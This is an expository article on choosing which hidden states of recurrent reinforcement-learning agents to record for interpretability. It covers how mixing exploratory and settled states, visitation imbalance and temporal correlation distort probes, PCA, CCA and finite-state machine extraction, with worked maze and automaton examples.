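# Choosing which states of a recurrent network to record for interpretability

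## Recurrent agents, their hidden states and why the sample matters

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks for text, speech and time series, and to control agents, which are programs that act in an environment and receive observations and rewards. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers in a hidden state represent and how they affect the output. They first have to run the network and save some of its hidden states. An agent passes through thousands of these states, some while it searches or makes mistakes and others while it repeats a route it has already found, so what the researchers find depends on which states they save.

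Two rules describe a recurrent agent at time step t:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) ~ π(a | o(t), h(t))

The update function f combines the current hidden state h(t) with the current observation o(t) to produce the next hidden state. The policy π uses the same two inputs to assign a probability to each possible action, and the agent either samples an action from those probabilities or takes the most likely one. The weights of f and π stay fixed after training, so anything the agent learns during a run must be stored in h.

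Agents need this memory because their observations are usually partial, so the current observation alone does not determine the best action. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test of this, the T-maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where the first observation shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction at the far end. The cells in between all look the same, and the junction looks the same wherever the goal is, so an agent without memory can only guess which way to turn. The paper also states the requirement formally. If G is the future return, a good hidden state s satisfies E[G | s] = E[G | s, history], which means that adding the full history would not improve a prediction of G made from s.

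Memory helps agents less when their observations are complete. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that, in simulated chemotherapy dosing, recurrent agents did only slightly better than memoryless ones under full observation but far better under partial observation.

### The maze agent

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, raised the sampling question for an agent that navigates mazes on a 10 by 10 grid. Every cell except the start and the goal becomes an obstacle with a probability of about 30%, and the generator discards any grid whose open cells are not all connected. The agent receives only the 3 by 3 patch of cells centred on it. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into an obstacle or off the grid has no effect.

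The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common recurrent design, with 128 activations in its hidden state. For each activation the GRU computes a proposed new value and a gate z between 0 and 1, then mixes old and new:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × proposed value

When z is close to 0, the GRU keeps the old value almost unchanged, so it can retain information about an obstacle the agent passed forty steps earlier. A linear layer then turns the hidden state into scores for the four moves.

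Li and Liu trained the agent with an evolution strategy. In each generation they tested 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network on 200 fresh mazes, and the copies with the shortest final paths had the most influence on the next generation's weights. After training, the agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 unseen mazes, with a path optimality of 0.92 on the last attempt (1 would presumably be the shortest possible route). Because short paths could also come from memorised patterns, Li and Liu did not take these results as proof that the network represents direction or distance, and they turned to its hidden states.

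When the agent reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start of the same maze but leaves its hidden state intact. This matters more for sampling than any other feature of the task. The agent wanders on its first attempts, but later attempts are short because the hidden state still holds what the agent learned about the layout. In ordinary runs, the agent typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a route.

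*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, a follow-up by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), kept this maze task and added arcade-style games and other recurrent architectures. It is less clear about how failed attempts are handled. In the text, the hidden state carries over after a timeout, but in the pseudocode it is reset to zero. Anyone who repeats the work has to choose between the two, and the choice determines whether a state late in the run carries traces of earlier failures.

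A recording of one run, or rollout, contains a search followed by repeated laps of a route. A route between opposite corners of the grid takes at least 18 moves, so about 250 steps of search yield as many hidden states as roughly fourteen laps. A recording is therefore mostly search at first and becomes mostly repetition if it runs very long. The states from the search, or exploratory states, vary a great deal, while each further lap adds near-copies of the same 18 settled states.

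### Three objections to recording ordinary runs

The obvious way to collect hidden states is to let the agent run and save everything. Li and Liu gave three reasons against it.

First, an agent that is still exploring does not follow the best routes. Recordings of it mix the eventual strategy with random and suboptimal moves, and may miss parts of the strategy.

Second, the data are incomplete and noisy. The agent's paths depend on the obstacles, the settings and its own wandering, so the path an analyst needs may never occur.

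Third, a recorded route does not show what caused it. The agent's move changes its next observation, the observation changes the hidden state, and the hidden state determines the next move. If one pattern of activations always accompanies a left turn, the pattern may have helped produce the turn, or it may only be a response to a corridor that bends left.

Li and Liu's answer to the third objection begins by treating the network and the maze as one system. With q(t) for the agent's position, they write:

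h(t+1) = f(h(t), obs(q(t)))

a(t) = g(h(t))

q(t+1) = e(q(t), a(t))

The function obs returns the 3 by 3 patch around a position, g picks the action and e moves the agent (the original also uses h for this last function). The system receives no outside input, so the pair (q, h) determines everything that follows. Li and Liu call this a hybrid dynamical system because q jumps between discrete cells while h varies continuously.

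These equations compute the action from h(t), which does not yet include the current observation, but the paper's diagram of the network computes it from h(t+1), which does. An analyst who saves states and actions together and follows the wrong version will pair each hidden state with the move from a neighbouring step, which differs from the correct move at every corner.

The objections differ in strength. The first depends on what the analyst wants to know, since the detours are the data for someone studying how the agent searches. Running more simulated mazes is easy and partly answers the second. Neither recording more states nor keeping only settled ones removes the third. An agent that walks the same loop receives the same observations on every lap, so a hidden state that merely reflected its input would repeat as regularly as one that held a plan. Telling the two apart requires interfering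 with the loop, as Li and Liu did when they replayed fixed observations to the network (cyclic stimulation) and when they overwrote the hidden state of a running agent (injection).

### Attractors, probes and correlations

Several tools for this work come from dynamical systems theory, which treats a hidden state as a point moving through a space with one axis per activation. An attractor is a set of states to which nearby states return. For example, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is the attractor.

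A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged for a given input, so that h* = f(h*, o). Not every fixed point is an attractor. The marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl is at a fixed point, and so is a marble balanced on top of a dome, but the slightest push sends the marble on the dome away for good. A slow point is a state that the update changes only slightly, like the position of a marble creeping across an almost level table.

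A limit cycle is a repeating sequence of states to which nearby states return. In both maze papers, the cycle consists of the combined states of the network and the environment. The reset at the goal puts the agent back at the start but doesn't change its hidden state. So if the hidden state also returns to its value from a lap earlier, the reset didn't directly cause that return.

The other tools are statistical. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable, such as the direction of travel, from hidden states. For a variable with two values, a linear probe fits a flat boundary between the states with one value and the states with the other. If the boundary also separates states that weren't used to fit it, the variable is readable from the states.

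Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, and analysts use it to plot 128-dimensional data in two dimensions. For a bicycle wheel, which looks like a circle from the side and a bar from the front, PCA gives the side view. Li and Liu applied PCA to settled hidden states and often found rings.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two datasets that describe the same events. Imagine a hiker with one set of instruments for the body and another for the terrain. CCA looks for the blend of body readings and the blend of terrain readings that rise and fall together most closely, then for a second pair, and so on. Li and Liu used hidden states as one dataset and pictures of the agent's paths, 441 pixels each, as the other. With X and Y for the two datasets, u and v for the blends and Σ for covariances, the first correlation is

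ρ = max over u, v of (uᵀ Σ_XY v) / √(uᵀ Σ_XX u · vᵀ Σ_YY v)

### A finding about the network is a finding about the sample

The network's weights enter that formula only through the recorded states, from which the analyst computes the covariances. The same is true of a principal component and of a probe's accuracy. "The network encodes direction" means that a simple rule recovers direction from these hidden states, and the claim may be false for other states from the same network. In the maze, the first principal component of whole rollouts could easily capture the difference between early and late attempts, while a PCA of settled laps can't reveal that difference because the sample contains no early attempts. Fixed points are a partial exception because they are properties of f itself, but researchers usually start their search for them from recorded states, so the sample still influences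 which ones they find.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured how much the choice can matter. The agents in this study steered small hidden automata, machines with a handful of internal states that change with each symbol. An agent observed the symbols but never the automaton's state, chose the symbol on about half of the steps and earned a reward if the automaton finished in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a probe to read the automaton's state from the network and scored it as

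recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

where the majority rate is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent state. A mean recovery below 0.5 counted as a failure.

Of 153 automata, 106 failed when the networks were probed on an on-policy sample, which contains states from runs in which the agent chose its own actions. Allchin then froze the networks and probed them again on a random-play sample, in which actions were drawn at random and the network only observed, and 112 failed. Ten that had passed on-policy now failed, and four that had failed now passed. Allchin attributes the ten new failures to the agents' habits, which had concentrated the on-policy recordings on a narrower mix of states and made the probe look better than it was. In total, about one in eleven verdicts changed between the two samples, even though the networks' weights were the same.

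The same problem had appeared earlier in language-model research. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model that is not recurrent. On questions from Quora, one neuron appeared to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. The readings differed partly because each collection of text occupied its own region of the model's activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised testing any interpretation on several datasets. The advice is sensible for recurrent agents too, because their exploratory and settled states may well occupy separate regions.

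The effect can be small. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that learns to read text out of a language model's activations. The tool's benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.274 when its developers changed part of the training data from ordinary web text to text the language model had produced itself.

For a recurrent agent there are five main candidates:

- On-policy: states from rollouts in which the agent chooses its own actions, with the search and the detours left in.
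- Settled: states from the part of a rollout after behaviour and activity have stopped changing or have begun to repeat.
- Relaxed to a slow point: states that a numerical search reaches by adjusting recorded states until the update barely changes them.
- Driven by replay: states that the network reaches when an experimenter feeds it one recorded sequence of observations over and over.
- Random play: states recorded while random draws supply the actions and the network only observes.

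Schlegel and colleagues argue that data for analysing a recurrent agent must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could actually experience, and that the policy generating them must also cover the range of possible interactions. On-policy and settled states meet the first requirement by construction but may not meet the second. Random play can cover more of that range, though a competent agent would hardly ever produce some of its histories. Slow points and replay may not meet even the first requirement, because a numerical search or a repeated input can take the network to states that no real run contains.

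## Recording ordinary runs, and how exploration distorts the results

An on-policy sample includes both exploration and settled laps, in proportions that nobody chose. Making a few decisions before the first run prevents many of the problems this causes.

### Setting up the recording

For every step, the analyst should save:

- the maze, the random seed, the number of the attempt, and the number of steps since the run and the attempt began
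- the agent's position and observation
- the hidden state before and after the update
- the score of every action, the action the agent took, and whether the move succeeded
- any reset, and whether it cleared the hidden state

Storing two copies of a 128-activation hidden state takes only about a kilobyte per step at ordinary precision, so a million steps fit in about a gigabyte. Having both copies lets the analyst check which hidden state produced which move, a point on which Li and Liu's equations and diagram are inconsistent.

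The analyst also has to choose between sampled actions and greedy ones, where the agent always takes its most likely move. If the obstacles are fixed, a greedy agent always produces the same run from a given maze and starting hidden state, so repeating the run only adds copies. A greedy agent can also get stuck in a loop. If its position and hidden state ever both return exactly to earlier values, it repeats the moves in between forever, whether or not they pass through the goal. Sampling gives more varied runs, but some of the detours then come from the random number generator rather than from anything in the hidden state. The saved scores help identify these detours because they include the network's low scores for unlikely moves.

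It is safest to record the agent under the setting it uses in the situation the analyst wants to explain. Even routine cleaning can change the agent under study. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recorded recurrent agents to replace them with small, checkable machines. In preliminary tests, sampled actions gave the best results in both training and evaluation. But for the recordings, the team removed illegal actions from the agents' options, which slightly affected performance but made the later analysis more stable.

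The number of runs needed depends on the rarest event that matters. If an event happens in a fraction r of runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching an event that happens in 1% of runs, an analyst needs 299 runs, and fitting a probe to that event takes many more. The number of steps is a poor guide, because steps within a run resemble one another. Hudák and colleagues recorded 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel environments, just over a million in total, but a million steps from a single maze would contain far less information.

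The similarity between neighboring steps also affects how the analyst tests a probe. If steps 100 and 102 are randomly assigned to the training data and step 101 to the test data, the probe can do well by matching near-copies. Each episode should therefore go entirely into either the training data or the test data. The maze tasks need a stricter split that keeps all attempts in the same maze together, because the hidden state carries over through the reset at the goal.

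### Labelling steps as exploratory or settled

Li and Liu's test for repetition can double as a labelling rule. They searched recordings for a period T such that

‖(q(t+T), h(t+T)) − (q(t), h(t))‖ ≤ ε

holds repeatedly, where q is the agent's position, h its hidden state and ε a small tolerance. As a labelling rule, this needs some additions. Positions should match exactly, since a distance that adds grid cells to activations has no natural scale. The match should hold for several laps in a row, say three. Each lap should also include the goal, because an agent that keeps pushing against a wall repeats itself too. Steps before the first qualifying lap count as exploratory, and the analyst can set aside any that remain doubtful.

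Li and colleagues used a looser criterion in their follow-up, collecting hidden states once behaviour had stabilised, typically after a few attempts. A fixed cut-off, such as the fifth attempt, is simpler still, but it will treat some exploration as settled behaviour in mazes where the agent learns slowly.

Whatever the rule, the analyst should fix it before looking at any plots. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust ε until the settled states form the cleanest picture. If the rule accepts only hidden states that repeat, the finding that settled hidden states form closed loops follows from the rule and is not evidence about the network. To support that claim, the analyst should label steps by behaviour alone, for example by requiring the same route on three consecutive attempts.

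Steps labeled "exploratory" can still be worth recording. Recurrent agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for instance, appear to do some of their planning during early moves that look idle.

### What mixing does to the covariance

PCA and CCA both start from covariances, so the effect of mixing is easy to calculate. Suppose that a fraction p of the recorded states are exploratory, with mean m_E and covariance C_E, and that the rest are settled, with mean m_S and covariance C_S. Write d = m_E − m_S for the gap between the two means. The mean of the whole recording is

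m = p m_E + (1 − p) m_S

so the exploratory mean lies (1 − p)d away from m, and the settled mean lies −pd away from it.

The covariance of the recording is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ. For an exploratory state, h − m is the sum of h − m_E and (1 − p)d. The first part averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the exploratory states contribute C_E + (1 − p)² d dᵀ. By the same argument, the settled states contribute C_S + p² d dᵀ. Weighting the two by p and 1 − p gives

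C = p C_E + (1 − p) C_S + [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] d dᵀ

The bracket simplifies to p(1 − p), which leaves

C = p C_E + (1 − p) C_S + p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The first two terms are a weighted average of the spread within each group. The last term comes entirely from the distance between the groups and would remain even if neither group had any spread.

For example, take a hidden state with only two axes. Settled states have a variance of 1.0 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. Exploratory states have variances of 0.2 and 1.0, and their mean is shifted by 3 on the second axis. With 30% exploration, the totals are

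axis 1: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76

axis 2: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 3² = 0.30 + 0.07 + 1.89 = 2.26

In the settled states alone, the leading principal component is axis 1. In the mixture it is axis 2, and the difference between the groups accounts for 1.89 of the 2.26 variance along it, or 84%. An analyst who reads this component as the main variable in the agent's route-following has mostly found whether the agent is searching.

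| Share of exploration | Variance on axis 1 | Variance on axis 2 | Part of axis 2 due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.57 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 2.26 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.80 | 80% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0% |

The switch happens where 1 − 0.8p equals 0.1 + 9.9p − 9p², at p ≈ 0.091, so about 9% exploration is enough to cause it. If the two groups had the same mean, the switch would take 53% exploration.

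Exploration easily makes up 9% of a maze recording. With the typical 250 steps of search and a route of 18 moves, the agent would have to complete about 140 settled laps before exploration fell below that share. The threshold in a trained network depends on the network's variances and on the size of the gap, which the analyst can measure once the steps are labeled.

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates the general problem with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several Gaussian clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur. PCA describes the single cloud well, but with several clouds it may produce dimensions that do not exist in the data.

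CCA has the same weakness. If the average hidden state and the average picture of the agent's path both shift between search and settled laps, the covariance between the two datasets gains a term equal to p(1 − p) times the product of the shifts, where p is the fraction of samples from exploration. Suppose one hidden-state axis and one picture axis each have a variance of 1 within each group, are uncorrelated within each group, and shift by 3 between groups. At 30% exploration, their correlation in the pooled data is 1.89/2.89, or about 0.65. Such shifts are plausible because a long, winding search covers more of the picture than a direct route does.

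### Time, visits, successive steps and echoes

In the maze task, almost everything changes with time since the start of the run, including the agent's knowledge of the layout. A probe for whether the agent knows where the goal is may therefore succeed by detecting elapsed time.

Neuroscientists have met this problem in recordings of animals that learn during an experiment. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode how much reward an animal expects from each action. They first simulated a learner choosing between two actions, with neurons that encoded the value of one action. The standard regression test identified 42% of these neurons. They then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The test also classified 42%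 of these as value-coding, although chance should have produced slightly less than 10%. The test assumed that trials were independent, but both the learned values and the firing rates changed slowly across trials. When they applied a corrected method to real recordings in which others had reported action-value neurons, they could not detect any.

Even without drift, any correlation between successive steps reduces the amount of independent evidence, and a GRU whose gates stay nearly closed produces successive states that are almost identical. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.95 between one step and the next, 250 steps contain the equivalent of about 13 independent pairs, by a standard approximation. In *Characterization and correction of the false-discovery rates in resting state connectivity*, 70% to 80% of pairs of optical brain recordings appeared significantly correlated,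 even though the recordings in each pair came from different people at different times.

Smoothness over time can also make PCA plots misleading. Dyer and Kording discuss a result by Shinn, who found that PCA turns smooth, shifted signals into oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting two of these components against each other can produce a curve that looks meaningful. So a ring in a PCA plot is weak evidence of a cycle until the analyst checks that the hidden state returns to its earlier value on all 128 axes.

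Mazes have a more specific problem, which is that the network visits some cells far more often than others. After fifty settled laps, the recording holds fifty visits to each cell on the route and perhaps one visit to a dead end, so a probe's average accuracy mostly reflects the route. The imbalance can also make a variable correlate with the phase of the run. An 18-move route from the top left corner to the bottom right consists of nine moves right and nine moves down. Every move up or left in that run comes from the search, so a probe that seems to distinguish up from down may instead be distinguishing the search from the settled laps.

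Finally, some activity merely echoes the last observation or action. The network has just processed a 3 by 3 patch of the maze, so its hidden state should reveal whether there is a wall to the left. Because the network's last layer is linear, a linear probe can recover the agent's preferred move from any network of this design, trained or not. Li and colleagues found that such echoes can be very stable. When they replayed recorded observations to a trained network, most of the resulting repeating patterns, which they call "merely entrained echoes of the input forcing", did not produce the right actions. A simple comparison is to fit a second probe to the latest observation, the last action and the elapsed time. Only what the hidden state adds to that probe's accuracy can count as evidence of memory.

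### Finite-state machines built from rollouts

The limits of rollouts are easiest to see in work that turns a recurrent agent into a finite-state machine. The machine has a list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. An analyst can read the table directly, which isn't possible with a GRU. Analysts usually fill in the table from recorded runs.

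Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Run the trained agent and collect its hidden states and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two small networks, one for hidden states and one for features, to compress each vector into units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1 and then to reconstruct the original.
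3. Insert these bottlenecks into the agent, so that its memory can take only a finite number of values, and fine-tune the result if it plays worse than the original.
4. Run the modified agent, list every transition that occurs, and merge equivalent states.

A bottleneck of 64 units, each with three possible values, allows 3⁶⁴ states, or about 3 × 10³⁰. In the game Breakout, the modified agent visited 1,898 of them. There were 1,874 distinct observations, so a transition table with one cell for each pair of state and observation had about 3.6 million cells. A recording of 100,000 steps could fill less than 3% of it. Koul and colleagues state that the table captures the transitions seen in the data. Any other transition is missing, even if the network would handle it well.

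Merging states can hide gaps in the recording. Koul and colleagues reduced the Breakout machine to between 8 and 11 states, using a 1959 minimisation method for machines with incomplete transition tables. Such a method can merge two states if no recorded transition distinguishes them. A machine may therefore be small because the agent's strategy is simple, or because the recording missed the situation in which the merged states would have led to different actions.

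Koul and colleagues added exploration to their Atari data. In each training episode, they let the agent play normally for a random number of steps, then replaced its action with a random one 30% of the time. They did this to make the bottlenecks' training data more diverse, and found that it made training more robust. They used the noisy episodes for the compression step, but took the transitions in the final table from runs of the modified agent.

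Even so, the best Breakout machine scored 423, against 773 for the original network. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. The original agent did this, but the machine did not and ran out of time. Koul and colleagues traced the lower score to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. Random actions probably did little to help, because clearing a board takes sustained competent play. Exploration adds variety near the states an agent already visits, but it can further reduce visits to states that take skill to reach.

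In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) argued that minimisation merges situations that look very different to a human reader, and worked with the larger, unmerged machines instead. They say they recorded a representative set of the agent's trajectories and mention no random actions of their own, although they followed the earlier study's choices for preprocessing, network design and training.

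Their main tool was pruning. At each state where the next step depended on the observation, they removed branches one at a time, starting with the least visited, and sent the machine down the most visited branch instead. If the score held up, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games, this removed every such decision point, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that didn't depend on the screen. In Pong, the agent had been choosing between loops according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but the choice didn't affect the score.

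The two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about Pong. Koul and colleagues found a machine in which each observation determined the action, so memory was unnecessary. Danesh and colleagues found one that needed no observations. The networks differed, but a simpler explanation is that these versions of the games were deterministic. When a game unfolds the same way every time, the screen and the step number can each be worked out from the other, so either is enough to pick the right action. Runs without variation therefore can't show which of the two the network relies on.

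Results from less predictable tasks support this reading. In a simulated lunar landing with randomness, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in another. In stochastic versions of the Atari games, different episodes produced mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their compression may be inadequate, or that the networks may store many fixed action patterns and follow whichever fits best. In either case, further episodes would keep adding states, so the table would never be complete.

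Later work has tried to rely less on what the agent happens to visit, though Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, still built their machines from samples and found that more data improved them. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) instead uses an algorithm that chooses input sequences and records the network's outputs. This can fill in transitions missing from ordinary runs, but some of the chosen sequences might be impossible in an agent's environment.

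Hudák and colleagues compared both ways of building the table from the same recordings. One method merges recorded histories with similar futures, so its machine reflects only what the agents did. The other trains a substitute network with a few discrete memory states to imitate the recorded actions, then queries it for every combination of memory state and observation. It discards memory states that can't be reached from the start. The resulting table has no gaps, but the entries for unrecorded combinations are extrapolated from the substitute, and the original agent might act differently there.

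They address this problem by testing the finished machine against a complete model of the environment, which gives its exact expected score, including in situations that the recording missed. In one maze, the recurrent agent averaged 8.86 in simulation. The merged machine scored 8.52 with 20 memory states on average, and the substitute's machine scored 8.54 with three. But a good score doesn't prove that the machine describes the network's inner workings. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent can act as if it were following the machine without working that way internally.

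### Signs of trouble and remedies

Several checks can reveal whether exploration is driving a result. For any direction v in the space of hidden states, the share of variance that comes from the gap between the groups is

p(1 − p)(vᵀd)² / (vᵀCv)

and a value such as the 84% in the example means that the component mostly separates the phases. The analyst can also discard half of the exploratory steps and see whether the leading component changes direction. Another useful plot shows the number of distinct states or transitions against the number of runs. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the recording is too short for any claim about what the agent never does.

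The remedy for correlations over time is a realistic baseline. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* measured false positives with simulated neurons whose activity was as correlated from trial to trial as that of real neurons. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* compared recordings with artificial "pseudo-sessions" for variables that the animal's behaviour does not affect, and used different baselines for choices and movements. In a maze, the analyst can build a similar baseline for a variable such as the goal's location by drawing new mazes from the same generator and pairing their goals with the old hidden states. Position and direction depend on the agent, so for these the analyst can pair the hidden states with values recorded in another run. A real finding should be clearly stronger than the results from these mismatched pairs.

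The most direct remedy for mixing is to analyse the phases separately. Danesh and colleagues did something similar by setting aside the opening and closing periods of Atari games, when the player's actions have no effect. In one machine for MsPacman, this reduced the number of decision points from 34 to 19, so nearly half of the apparent decisions had come from those periods.

To analyze both phases together, an analyst can first subtract each phase's mean. This removes the gap term. In the example at 30% exploration, the variances become 0.76 and 0.37, so axis 1 again has the larger variance. However, the covariances within the phases still mix, and the subtraction also removes any real information about how the network's memory differs between searching and following a route.

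The analyst can match exploratory and settled states from the same cell, with the same surroundings and the same last move, so that position and input cannot explain a difference between them. Matching on time since the start is harder and requires comparing different runs, because exploration comes first within each run. The agent settles early in some mazes and late in others, so step 200 may belong to either phase. Many states will have no match, including nearly all those from dead ends, so the conclusions apply only to cells the agent visits in both phases.

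Reweighting uses more of the data. To imitate a recording with a share p* of exploration, the analyst gives each exploratory state the weight p*/p and each settled state the weight (1 − p*)/(1 − p). Weighting each state by one over the number of visits to its cell evens out the map in the same way. With the fifty laps described above, a single visit to a dead end then counts as much as fifty visits to a cell on the route, so one unusual state can dominate the result. No single value of p* is correct, so it is better to repeat the analysis over a range of values and report where the leading component switches. Reweighting can't add states that the agent never visited, and including them requires a different sample.

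## Telling what a network encodes from where its behaviour takes it

A competent agent spends most of its time in a few situations, so an analyst can often guess where it is without looking at the network. If an agent spends 90% of its recorded steps in the same room, always guessing that room is right 90% of the time. Because of this visitation problem, a probe's accuracy depends on both what the network stores and where the agent goes. Separating exploratory from settled states does not remove the problem, because it also arises within each phase.

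Allchin's recovery score corrects for the simplest form of the problem by dividing a probe's improvement over the majority rate by the largest improvement possible. A probe with 95% accuracy against a majority rate of 90% scores 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, and a probe with 75% accuracy against a majority rate of 50% scores the same (0.25/0.50). Both probes avoid half the errors that always guessing the most common class would make.

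The correction is incomplete because recovery still depends on how often the agent visits each state. If a machine has six states, A to F, and a network encodes A and B but nothing that separates the other four, the best probe identifies A and B correctly and gives one fixed answer for the rest. When the agent spends 50% of its time in A, 40% in B and 2.5% in each of the others, the probe's accuracy is 92.5% and its recovery is 0.85. When all six states are equally common, accuracy falls to 50% and recovery to 0.40. With a pass mark of 0.5, the same network passes on the first sample and fails on the second. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each state, is 50% in both cases, and Allchin reports it alongside recovery.

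### When behaviour gives the answer away

Balanced accuracy does not help if the agent's habits correlate the variable with something else in the hidden state. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes an example in a version of the T-maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, must reach the matching goal at the far end, and always observes its own location. A trained agent can take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From the second step on, its location reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal and still turn the right way. When the researchers added ice that pushed trained agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

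A probe for the signal could score 100% on the on-policy sample by reading location, even if the network no longer encoded the signal. If the two signals were equally common, recovery and balanced accuracy would also be perfect. Random actions don't depend on the signal, so location is unrelated to it in a random-play sample, and the probe would succeed only if the network still encoded the signal.

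Random play doesn't remove every such correlation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analyses a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. An agent that chose the best action 90% of the time held the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last cell before the door. An agent that moved at random held it on 83.2% of its visits, because it started close to the key. Part of the correlation comes from the layout, so changing the policy doesn't remove it.

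A more general remedy is to raise the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe with a floor, the score attainable from simple inputs that the analyst names in advance, and a ceiling, the score attainable from the full input:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Recovery is the special case in which the floor is the majority rate and the ceiling is 100%. For the signal in the T-maze, the obvious simple input is location. In an on-policy sample, this puts the floor at 100%. No probe can score higher, so no probe score from that sample can show that the network remembers the signal.

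The choice of floor can reverse a conclusion. Garg re-examined a linear probe that classified each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from the states of a network trained on move sequences. The probe's accuracy was 0.74. With chance (0.46) as the floor, it recovered about 52% of the headroom, which is the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. But a classifier that used who had placed each disc and ignored flips reached 0.80, and with that as the floor the probe's share of the headroom is −30%. A linear probe for "mine, theirs or empty" had an accuracy of 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom above its own floor. The network did encode the effect of flips, but as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white.

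### Hidden automata with known states

Allchin's automata allow a cleaner test because the analyst knows the true state at every step. In the parity task, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the count ends even. In the mod 3 task, the symbols form a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by 3. Besides the symbols, the agent sees whether it controls the current step and how much time remains. The symbols determine the state, so a network with enough memory can always compute it.

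Allchin first calculates the best possible return. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, c the chance that the agent controls a step, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a. Then

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is an accepting state, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c × max over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) × mean over a of V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

In the parity task with c = 0.5, an agent that controls the last step can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin divides every agent's success rate by the optimum, so a return of 0.67 on parity is no better than random. For mod 3, random play gives a return of 0.48.

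Besides fitting linear probes to the on-policy and random-play samples, Allchin used two further tests:

- The supervised capacity test trains a network of the same design to name the state directly. If it succeeds, the design can hold the state, and a failure in the agent must come from its training.
- The interventional probe edits the activations along the direction that the linear probe found. It checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as the automaton's rules predict, and compares the result with an equally large edit in a random direction.

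The GRU passed the capacity test with an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times the training length. The agents did less well. Allchin trained GRU agents with a simple learning algorithm, A2C, and a stronger one, PPO. Each algorithm either credited every step with the full final reward (broadcast) or gave earlier steps less (discounted). The table shows averages over five networks. The probe gap is on-policy accuracy minus the majority rate.

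| Training | Parity return | Parity probe gap | Mod 3 return | Mod 3 probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Supervised ceiling | – | +0.46 | – | +0.60 |

The algorithm mattered more than the credit scheme. After five times as much training, A2C with broadcast credit reached a return of 0.95 and a gap of +0.34 on mod 3, but it stayed at the random level on parity.

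The PPO agents' own behaviour lowers the largest gap that even a perfect probe could reach between its accuracy and the majority rate. Allchin describes PPO's recovery as partial and well below the supervised ceiling, but that ceiling comes from random play. An agent that makes the count even whenever it controls a symbol is in the even state after 75% of steps, so a perfect probe beats the majority rate by only 25 points, compared with 50 if both states were equally common. A gap of +0.20 would mean a recovery of 0.80 for that agent, but only 0.40 if it visited both states equally often.

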